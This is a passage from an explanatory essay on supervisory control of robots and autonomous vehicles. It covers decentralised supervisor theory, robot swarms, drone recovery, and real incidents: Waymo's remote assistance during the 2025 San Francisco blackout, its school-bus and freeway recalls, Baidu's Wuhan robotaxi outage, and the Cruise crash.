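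The result assumes that there are at least two supervisors with different partial views, that they don't exchange messages while the system runs, and that the algorithm has to work for every finite-state system and rule. It also depends on the nonblocking requirement. According to *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), the existence question is decidable if the supervisors only have to be safe, but undecidable if they also have to be nonblocking.

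Checking whether a particular rule is co-observable is much easier. Course notes by Schmidt, a control engineer at Çankaya University, give a method for two supervisors. The work it takes is proportional to the number of states in the system times the cube of the number of states in the rule. For the two-robot corridor that is 9 × 8³, or 4,608 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Each additional supervisor multiplies the work by the number of states in the rule, so the method would need shortcuts for ten robots.

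Decentralised supervisors also have no guaranteed best solution. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, point out that combining two co-observable sets of histories may produce a set that is not co-observable. In the corridor without a token, the rule "only robot 1 may ever enter" is safe, and so is "only robot 2 may ever enter". Local supervisors can enforce either rule, but they cannot enforce "whichever enters first keeps the corridor", because neither would detect the other robot entering. Somebody has to choose which robot to favour, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Cai and colleagues propose a stricter condition that does have a largest solution, though it sometimes forbids more than necessary.

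These results mean that engineers can't count on software to turn every global rule into local ones. But they can still design a protocol such as the token themselves and have software check it, so the results are a weaker argument for central control than they may seem.

### Six hundred robots with their own supervisors

In *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics* (2016), Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues used the theory to program physical robots. They specified what each robot could and should do, and software generated the supervisor and its code. Each robot executed its own supervisor on board. They ran 50 trials across four tasks.

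The largest task used 600 Kilobots, small robots that exchange short-range messages, in an arena 2.2 metres square. Some were stationary leaders, and the rest were green or blue followers. Each leader had to gather a group in which the numbers of green and blue followers differed by at most one. Followers wandered while broadcasting their class and identification code. A leader that received this message made an offer only if the follower would keep its group balanced, and the follower then stopped and accepted. The leader's balance rule had three states: even, one extra blue, or one extra green. No robot had a list of the whole swarm, and the supervisors took up 1,704 bytes of each robot's memory.

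Lopes and colleagues ran this task ten times, for up to ten minutes each, and reported that the robots formed the groups as intended. They judged this by eye and conceded that 600 robots are hard to monitor. They did not report how many groups were balanced, so the trials are better evidence that the software runs on hundreds of robots than that it balances every group.

In another task, 40 e-pucks, the wheeled robots that Winfield's team used, had to gather in one place without exchanging messages. Each used its camera only to detect whether another robot was straight ahead. It turned on the spot if it saw one and reversed along a curve if it didn't. In five of the ten trials, one to three robots stopped responding, but the rest gathered every time. A robot that breaks down in this swarm is only an obstacle to the others, but if it were holding a corridor token, it would stop them all.

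Splitting the supervisor by rule saved memory in most of the tasks. When robots had to separate into groups around leaders of different colours, a single supervisor needed 128 states and 696 transitions, while the split version needed 32 and 103. Both versions run on one robot, so the comparison doesn't test whether a swarm needs a central commander. The formal guarantees also ensure only that each robot's program obeys its own rules and never gets stuck, not that the swarm will gather or form balanced groups.

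### A drone that has lost its position

In *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues, including Rudie (2026), simulated ten drones, each carrying its own copies of the supervisors for patrolling and for finding the way back. Missing information limits what a supervisor can safely allow in the simulation. They object to central planners because computation and communication times grow with the team and the planner is a single point of failure.

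The map is a five-by-five grid of numbered zones, with the patrol area in the middle and a no-fly zone all around. Two zones are hazardous because a drone there may drift out without detecting it. A fault moves one drone to an outer zone, and its supervisor has only a list of zones where the drone might be. The supervisor may allow a move only if it is safe from every zone on the list.

A longer list can make the journey home much slower. A drone that started in zone 2 took 32.5 seconds to return when its list contained zones 1 and 2, and 262.5 seconds when the list also included zones 6 and 7. In the last of the four trials, the list was the entire top row. Every zone in that row has the edge of the map to its north. Zone 1 also has the edge to its west, and zone 5 has the edge to its east and a hazardous zone to its south. The algorithm therefore found no solution, and the drone stalled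 where it was.

Burns and colleagues allow only one lost drone at a time. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the map and the number of events, and they have not yet run the method on real hardware. A drone that carries its supervisor on board does not depend on a central planner, but it still needs better information about its position. A neighbour that had spotted the lost drone could have sent a single message that shortened its list of possible positions enough to get it moving, without needing any authority over it.

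### Sharing information without a single commander

A designer can check whether a task needs shared information by looking for two histories that look identical to every supervisor able to veto an event but require different decisions about it. The gathering e-pucks could do their task using only their own cameras. The corridor robots need to share information if they can't detect each other. The Kilobots also need to share information, because a leader can't keep its group balanced without learning each follower's class.

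When the robots do need to coordinate, whoever can veto a move must have the relevant information, which a design can ensure by sending them the information or by giving the veto to whoever already has it. A central supervisor meets this requirement by holding all the information and all the vetoes. The token meets it by passing one fact between equal robots, none of which can order another to move. The need to coordinate therefore doesn't by itself justify a single commander, whether a program or a person in charge of a large swarm.

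A central supervisor still has practical advantages. If there is a fire, a control room can close the corridor to every robot at once, while in the token system somebody would have to get the token and keep it. After a collision, an investigator could read one central log instead of collecting ten and matching their timestamps.

Local supervisors also don't guarantee that control is dispersed. Somebody writes the token program and installs it on all ten robots, so a single mistake in it can make them all fail. Anyone who can replace the program on every robot could command the whole fleet, even though each robot appears to decide for itself.

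Whoever supplies the shared information also has power. Suppose the robots rely on a sensor above the corridor that reports whether the corridor is free. The sensor cannot block a robot directly, but if it always reports "occupied", each robot's own supervisor will keep that robot out. If it falsely reports "free", two robots may enter from opposite ends. A short-range detector on each robot would provide an independent check against false "free" reports. Two robots with the speed and braking of the earlier delivery robot and a local reaction time of 0.1 seconds could both stop in time if they detected each other from about 1.4 metres apart.

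## Waymo's remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

In the corridor example, a slow message only delayed the robots. On a public street, a robot that stops to wait for an answer also holds up everyone behind it, including ambulances. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has more than 3,000 self-driving cars, which share a pool of about 70 people who respond to their requests for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco triggered more requests than the pool could handle, and cars stalled across the city.

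### The car can overrule the person

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. According to Waymo's reply to Markey (2026), the driving software on the car is the primary controller. When the software is in an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who answers a question or suggests a path. The software then checks the advice against current conditions and uses or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

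An exchange typically lasts seconds. The agent then returns to the pool and takes the next request, which can come from any car. Agents don't watch cars between requests, which spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge found people do badly, but an agent knows nothing about a car's situation until the request arrives.

Unlike most of the supervisors described so far, Waymo's remote agents can't veto the primary controller. They can only advise the car, which can reject their advice. One tool goes further, letting a specially trained agent prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more power. It told Markey that, as a last resort, they may teleoperate a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

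Waymo's *Advice, not control*, a public summary of its remote assistance, reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, as of 17 February 2026. The fleet has just over 3,000 cars, so there is one agent for roughly every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 include an American team that handles collisions, police and towing.

The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. A round trip to the Philippines therefore takes about half a second, plus the time the agent needs to respond. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", but it relies on the car, not the agents, to prevent collisions. Markey also asked for the worst-case delay, which Waymo did not give.

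If a car loses its connection, it is designed to keep driving until it can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over in a suitable place. If a centre fails, its requests go to another one. Waymo attributes the trouble in December to too many requests at the same time, not to either of these failures.

### Dark traffic lights on 20 December

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's San Francisco customers, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

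Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car might also ask an agent to confirm that it should cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the San Francisco power cut, many cars reached dark lights at once. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

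Videos showed cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, while other drivers swerved around them. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of separate cars was probably lower because one car could stall several times.

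People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In January, a Waymo representative told the state utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA counts at least three such cars.

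The outage showed that a remote agent can have more power in practice than the word "advice" suggests. As long as a car waits for confirmation before crossing, the agent can in effect veto the crossing, and an unanswered request keeps the car stopped just as a "no" would. The car's ability to reject advice doesn't help when no advice has arrived.

Some of the cars were also blocking each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent. As in the corridor problem, an agent who clears one car to proceed doesn't help if the car in front is waiting for a different agent.

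Central control helped end the disruption. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately, and that the company complied. Waymo paused the service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Arranging this with thousands of separate owners would have taken far longer.

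The mayor could not stop the cars himself. The city's check on Waymo was weak because it depended on reaching the company by telephone. The mayor asked for a direct line, and city officials later complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond to the city in one case.

Waymo's main technical change was a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. By the time of a city hearing in March 2026, it had added training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, its representatives declined to disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have the capacity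 to respond faster.

### An illustration of how the queue grows

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need an answer, so apart from the 70 agents, the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2,500 cars are on the road and each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. The number of agents needed is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

| How often each car needs an answer | Requests per hour | Agents needed |
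|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 2,500 | 21 |
| Every 18 minutes | 8,333 | 69 |
| Every 10 minutes | 15,000 | 125 |

On a quiet day, with one request per car per hour, fewer than a third of the 70 agents are busy. If a power cut raises the rate to one request per car every ten minutes, 250 requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer only 140, so the backlog at first grows by 110 requests a minute.

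The queue of requests eventually stops growing if each waiting car stands still and sends no further requests. Once 1,100 cars have stopped, the other 1,400 send 140 requests a minute, the most the agents can handle. From then on, 44 per cent of the fleet is stationary at any moment, and each car waits nearly eight minutes for an answer.

Waits stay short until each car needs an answer about every 18 minutes. If cars need answers more often than that, hundreds of them soon stop. Good performance on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of how the pool would cope in an emergency. Waymo's checks may have survived smaller outages only because demand stayed below this limit.

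A company in this position can find 55 more agents, reduce the time per request to under 17 seconds, cut the number of requests by 44 per cent, or take 1,100 cars off the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more staff or reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. That protects against a surge whatever its cause. Waymo's update on power cuts reduces the number of requests, which is cheaper, but it helps only with that kind of emergency. An earthquake could cause the cars to request help for different reasons.

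Unlike the surge in this example, the real one in December was concentrated in one city, so it did not affect most of Waymo's fleet. But Waymo certifies agents separately for each kind of request, so some of the 70 may not have been able to answer these, and a chaotic intersection may take longer than 30 seconds to assess.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant can answer promptly and still be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a case.

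On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

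*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that this case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The argument has merit. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something its software has already detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But if it asks a question because its software is unsure, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

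Markey's staff also ask whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published the report. The case is poor evidence for the senator's separate objection to overseas agents, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's American centres have shorter delays than its overseas ones.

Waymo could make the design more cautious by requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that a school bus's signals are off. An agent who wrongly says the signals are on delays the car a little, but one who wrongly says they are off may let it drive past children. The second check would add to the queue, but only for the small share of requests that concern school buses.

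Agents can also do things that the driving software can't. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to a separate NTSB investigation. The student had minor injuries.

### Faults and fixes that reach every car

The Austin incident came after Waymo had recalled its fleet over school buses. This kind of recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns all the cars and can fix them with a software update, so nobody has to take them to a garage.

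NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to one software release from August 2025. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo rolled out the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

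Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

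A central update put the fault in every car within weeks, and another delivered the correction to every car in 12 days. But a correction that reaches every car may still not solve the problem. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

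Those later violations may have had more than one cause. In the January incident, the car stopped correctly and moved only after the agent's answer, so a correction to the prediction software could not have prevented that mistake. A regulator that sees only that cars are still passing buses can't tell whether the software or the agents need attention. It also needs the record of the cars' requests and the agents' answers.

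Waymo issued further recalls in 2026. The details of the first two in the table come from its filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The number of cars in the last two comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the filings on the car-news site AutoSpies.

| Fault | Cars | First response | Software correction |
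|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Waymo excluded more times and places with a flood risk on 20 April | In development when Waymo filed the recall in May |
| Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May | Installed 16–29 June |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Waymo suspended freeway driving in November | In development on 20 November |
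| Moving off after an officer had signalled the car to stop | 4,488 | None reported | Completed 6 November |

The flood recall shows how fast central correction can be. On 20 April, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when every car in the fleet could drive. But in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

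### The freeway ban

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in three metropolitan areas in November 2025. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A human driver who misreads a set of cones takes one car into a closed lane, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the mistake while the cones are there, which is why one fault could produce seven incidents in a day.

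A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one of the May incidents to CBS San Francisco. His car sped up through a construction zone with police chasing it, and he told his fiancée that they were going to die. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, and Waymo gave Slade three free rides.

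Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways, improved their recognition of construction zones and began to return them on 25 June. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter these zones. This helps cars in a dangerous place, but it sends more requests to the remote assistance pool that was overwhelmed in December.

The correction didn't last. AutoSpies reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another case, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a "traffic break", a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to keep anyone from passing, often so crews can clear the road ahead.

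On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had happened after Waymo made corrections in response to the May incidents. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The following week, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets too. It kept its service running on ordinary streets and planned to continue freeway testing with a specialist behind the wheel.

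The ban is a much stronger check than the mayor's phone call. The DMV can ban a whole class of driving without Waymo's agreement, and Waymo has to produce evidence before the DMV will lift the ban. But the DMV acted only after a series of incidents, and Waymo knew how its cars were behaving before the DMV did.

Waymo filed the last two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, while it was still working on the freeway correction. The recall over officers' hand signals followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

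The officer was acting as a human supervisor on the spot, but the car followed the override only while it could detect the officer. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, the override should have been latched, so that it stayed in force until the officer released the car. However, a car that never notices the release will block the intersection, as many did in December. Whether the officer has released the car is a reasonable question to refer to a remote agent, if one is free.

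### Waymo's safety record and its critics

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By mid-2026 it was claiming a 13-fold reduction (about 92 per cent) over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

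These comparisons are Waymo's own, but if they are even roughly right, the cars have prevented many serious injuries. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its total crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

A crash rate leaves out most of the failures described here, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or passing a school bus without hitting a child. It is also a poor measure of rare events that affect many cars at once. A fleet could have an excellent record over a year of ordinary driving and still obstruct a city on the day of a disaster. Waymo's freeway service was only a year old when the ban came, so most of the miles behind its safety claims probably provide little evidence about freeway safety.

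TNW argues that Waymo is expanding faster than its software can learn to handle unusual situations. The two freeway recalls support this, since Waymo returned its cars to freeways in June and had to withdraw them again in November. But both times, Waymo withdrew the cars before anyone reported an injury from these incidents.

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. His staff object that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences and may not know American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains them in those rules, recertifies all agents every six months and leaves complex emergencies to the American team. Comparing the two groups' error rates would be the best way to settle the argument, but nobody has published them.

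The more serious objection is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need human help. Waymo says the raw number of requests doesn't reflect how well its cars drive, because the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. It also says the figures would help competitors. The first reason is fair as a point about driving skill, but the queue calculation shows why outsiders still need the numbers. They can't tell whether 70 agents are enough without knowing the rate of requests in an emergency, how long each one takes and how many qualified agents are on duty.

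Waymo keeps the necessary records, logging every exchange between an agent and a car in its own databases. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme, visited one of the centres and confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidelines. The audit took place before the power cut and examined training and procedures. Unlike the NTSB's investigation in Austin, it didn't reconstruct a particular incident.

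Commercial secrecy is a reason to keep the figures out of a senator's published report, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Waymo's objection was to sharing them in a letter without legal protection. With the request logs from 20 December, a regulator could calculate how many agents the city would have needed that evening. It could also require Waymo to show that it can either supply that many or take enough cars off the road in time.

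## Two robotaxi failures that outsiders could not explain

Waymo at least told the public why its cars had stalled in San Francisco, but the Chinese internet company Baidu has not explained why more than 100 of its Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. On 2 October 2023, a car run by General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and a state regulator first heard about the dragging from another government agency. Baidu and Cruise each controlled their cars and held the records of what the cars had done.

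### The night of 31 March in Wuhan

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode reports that some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and that other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car until the early hours, getting passengers out and having the cars towed. The police reported no injuries.

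The official police statement blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). An Associated Press story in Newsday attributes "more than 100" to the police's preliminary investigation. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so part of the fleet may have kept running.

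Passengers could open the doors, but that didn't always help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped just after a corner. A message on the car's screen promised staff within five minutes. After ten minutes without help, the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered in just over ten seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out and walked away.

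Lu Guanggu fared worse when his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). He stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and the app still showed his trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

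Another passenger pressed the SOS button several times, but the system cut off each call, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). He called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. Passing traffic police helped a passenger named Zhou get out, but Apollo Go still charged her the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. When a City News Service reporter called customer service, the representative claimed to know of no wider fault and asked for a vehicle number.

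The SOS buttons evidently worked in at least two cars, although TechNode reports that they failed. Even if every button worked, a shortage of staff to handle 100 simultaneous emergencies would explain why the lines were busy and why an agent who did answer could only tell a passenger that help was coming.

### A cloud fault is likely but unconfirmed

Many reports say the cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud, the remote servers that communicate with the fleet. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a strategy of stopping on the spot, but it names no source.

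Some evidence supports this explanation. Apollo Go told passengers about a network problem. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang interviewed, argued that a communication breakdown was more likely than the driving software to cause a simultaneous stop.

The timing points to a common-cause failure. If 500 cars are on the road and each stops by chance once in 1,000 hours, the city can expect one stopped car every two hours. A hundred in one evening would be practically impossible without a shared cause. But besides a connection to the cloud, the cars may share a software version, a map or a security certificate, and a fault in any of these could stop many of them at once.

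Lu said that his car pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, so it could still steer and drive. That is consistent with the car waiting for permission or for its connection to return. It is less consistent with a permanent failure of the driving software, though a restart might have fixed a temporary one.

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the findings. In July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. On 5 September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

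### China freezes new permits

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month, three national agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements. China also stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention, so no company could add robotaxis to its fleet, start a new test project or expand to another city. These details come from unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report, which The Star published as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

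Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running but were subject to the same freeze. The freeze was a reasonable precaution if their cars might also stop in traffic when a shared service failed. If the fault was unique to Baidu, the freeze held back companies that didn't have it. Outsiders can't tell which is true because the cause is secret.

The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Residents of Wuhan saw Apollo Go cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers, and by early August passengers could book rides in three districts. According to FintecDaily, the service returned cautiously to outlying areas with simpler traffic, where some customers waited a long time for a car.

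On 30 July, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The version its drafters completed in June required a car's own on-board system to handle poor communications or a failure of remote assistance, 凤凰网 reports. This requirement would address the suspected weakness, but Baidu's cars were back in Wuhan about eleven months before the standard takes effect.

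Baidu's published safety figures, like Waymo's crash rates, leave out cars that stall without hitting anything. In an August press release, Baidu (2026) reported roughly one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres driven by its driverless cars, or about 17 in 240 million kilometres.

### The Cruise car that moved again

The Cruise crash left a much fuller public record, mostly because several authorities investigated it and the company commissioned its own inquiry. At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a woman crossing the street at Fifth and Market in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped.

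The car then moved off with the woman underneath it. According to the California DMV's order of 24 October 2023, the car travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's recall filing, the car moved because its software classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor side impact, because a car at the kerb is less likely to be hit again and doesn't block traffic. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check that.

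Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the woman's legs had been visible to one of the side cameras, but the software had lost track of her. The car stopped the second time only because it detected a mismatch in its wheel speeds and treated that as a mechanical fault. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

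A remote assistant could not have prevented the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel's timeline, the first video clip reached Cruise's remote assistance centre about three minutes after the crash. The 14-second clip showed the collision but not the dragging.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, Cruise employees had footage of the dragging. The company showed DMV officials a video at a meeting that day. According to the DMV, the video ended at the car's first stop, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Eleven days later, it suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars.

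Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to play it but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. Journalists received a version of the video without the dragging.

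The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. Cruise and General Motors commissioned the report, so its criticisms carry more weight than its finding about intent. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

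| Authority | Action against Cruise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its driverless permits | October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports | September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine and deferred prosecution for a false report | November 2024 |

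The fines totaled about $2.1 million, very little for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the DMV's order, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Meanwhile, other cars with the same collision software had stayed on the road for more than three weeks. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. If Cruise's own estimate was right, a repeat during those weeks was unlikely, but regulators who didn't know about the dragging had no reason to ask for an estimate.

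### When to stop and when to pull over

The Wuhan cars stopped in traffic when they should have pulled over, while the San Francisco car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. A fixed rule, whether to stop at once or to pull over, would have been wrong in one of these cases.

A supervisor therefore needs to know why the car is stopping. A car that has only lost its connection can usually keep driving on its own sensors until it finds a safe place to stop, as Waymo's cars are designed to do. A car that may have hit someone should normally stay still until a person or a reliable sensor has checked underneath it. *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), the voluntary Chinese standard that the new one replaces, calls for a car to stop when it detects a collision, unless the manufacturer specifies otherwise. Some exception is necessary because a car on a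 railway crossing may have to move even after a crash.

Stopping on the spot is a reasonable fallback for one car if other drivers can get past and help arrives soon. Both conditions may fail when many cars stop together. Suppose again that 500 cars are on the road and each stops in traffic once every 1,000 hours on average, but now a tenth of those stops come from a shared fault that stops every car at once. Individual breakdowns still happen about once every two hours. But about every 14 months of continuous service (10,000 hours), all 500 cars stop together. Ten recovery crews that each need 20 minutes per car would take nearly 17 hours to clear them.

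The average number of stops per car would be the same whether cars broke down independently or together, so a company that reports only averages can hide this danger without stating anything false.

One remedy is to divide the fleet. If ten groups of 50 cars used separate servers and received software updates on different days, many shared faults would stop only one group at a time. The same ten crews could clear 50 cars in an hour and 40 minutes. But failures of a whole group would be more frequent, and fixes would take longer to reach every car. Operators could send urgent fixes to all the cars at once, but those fixes get the least testing.

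### What an independent recorder would have to log

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously log sensor data and the robot's relevant internal state, including its decisions, so that an investigator could work out why an accident had happened. Winfield, who helped design the Ethical Layer, wrote the paper with the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, and in 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders on social robots.

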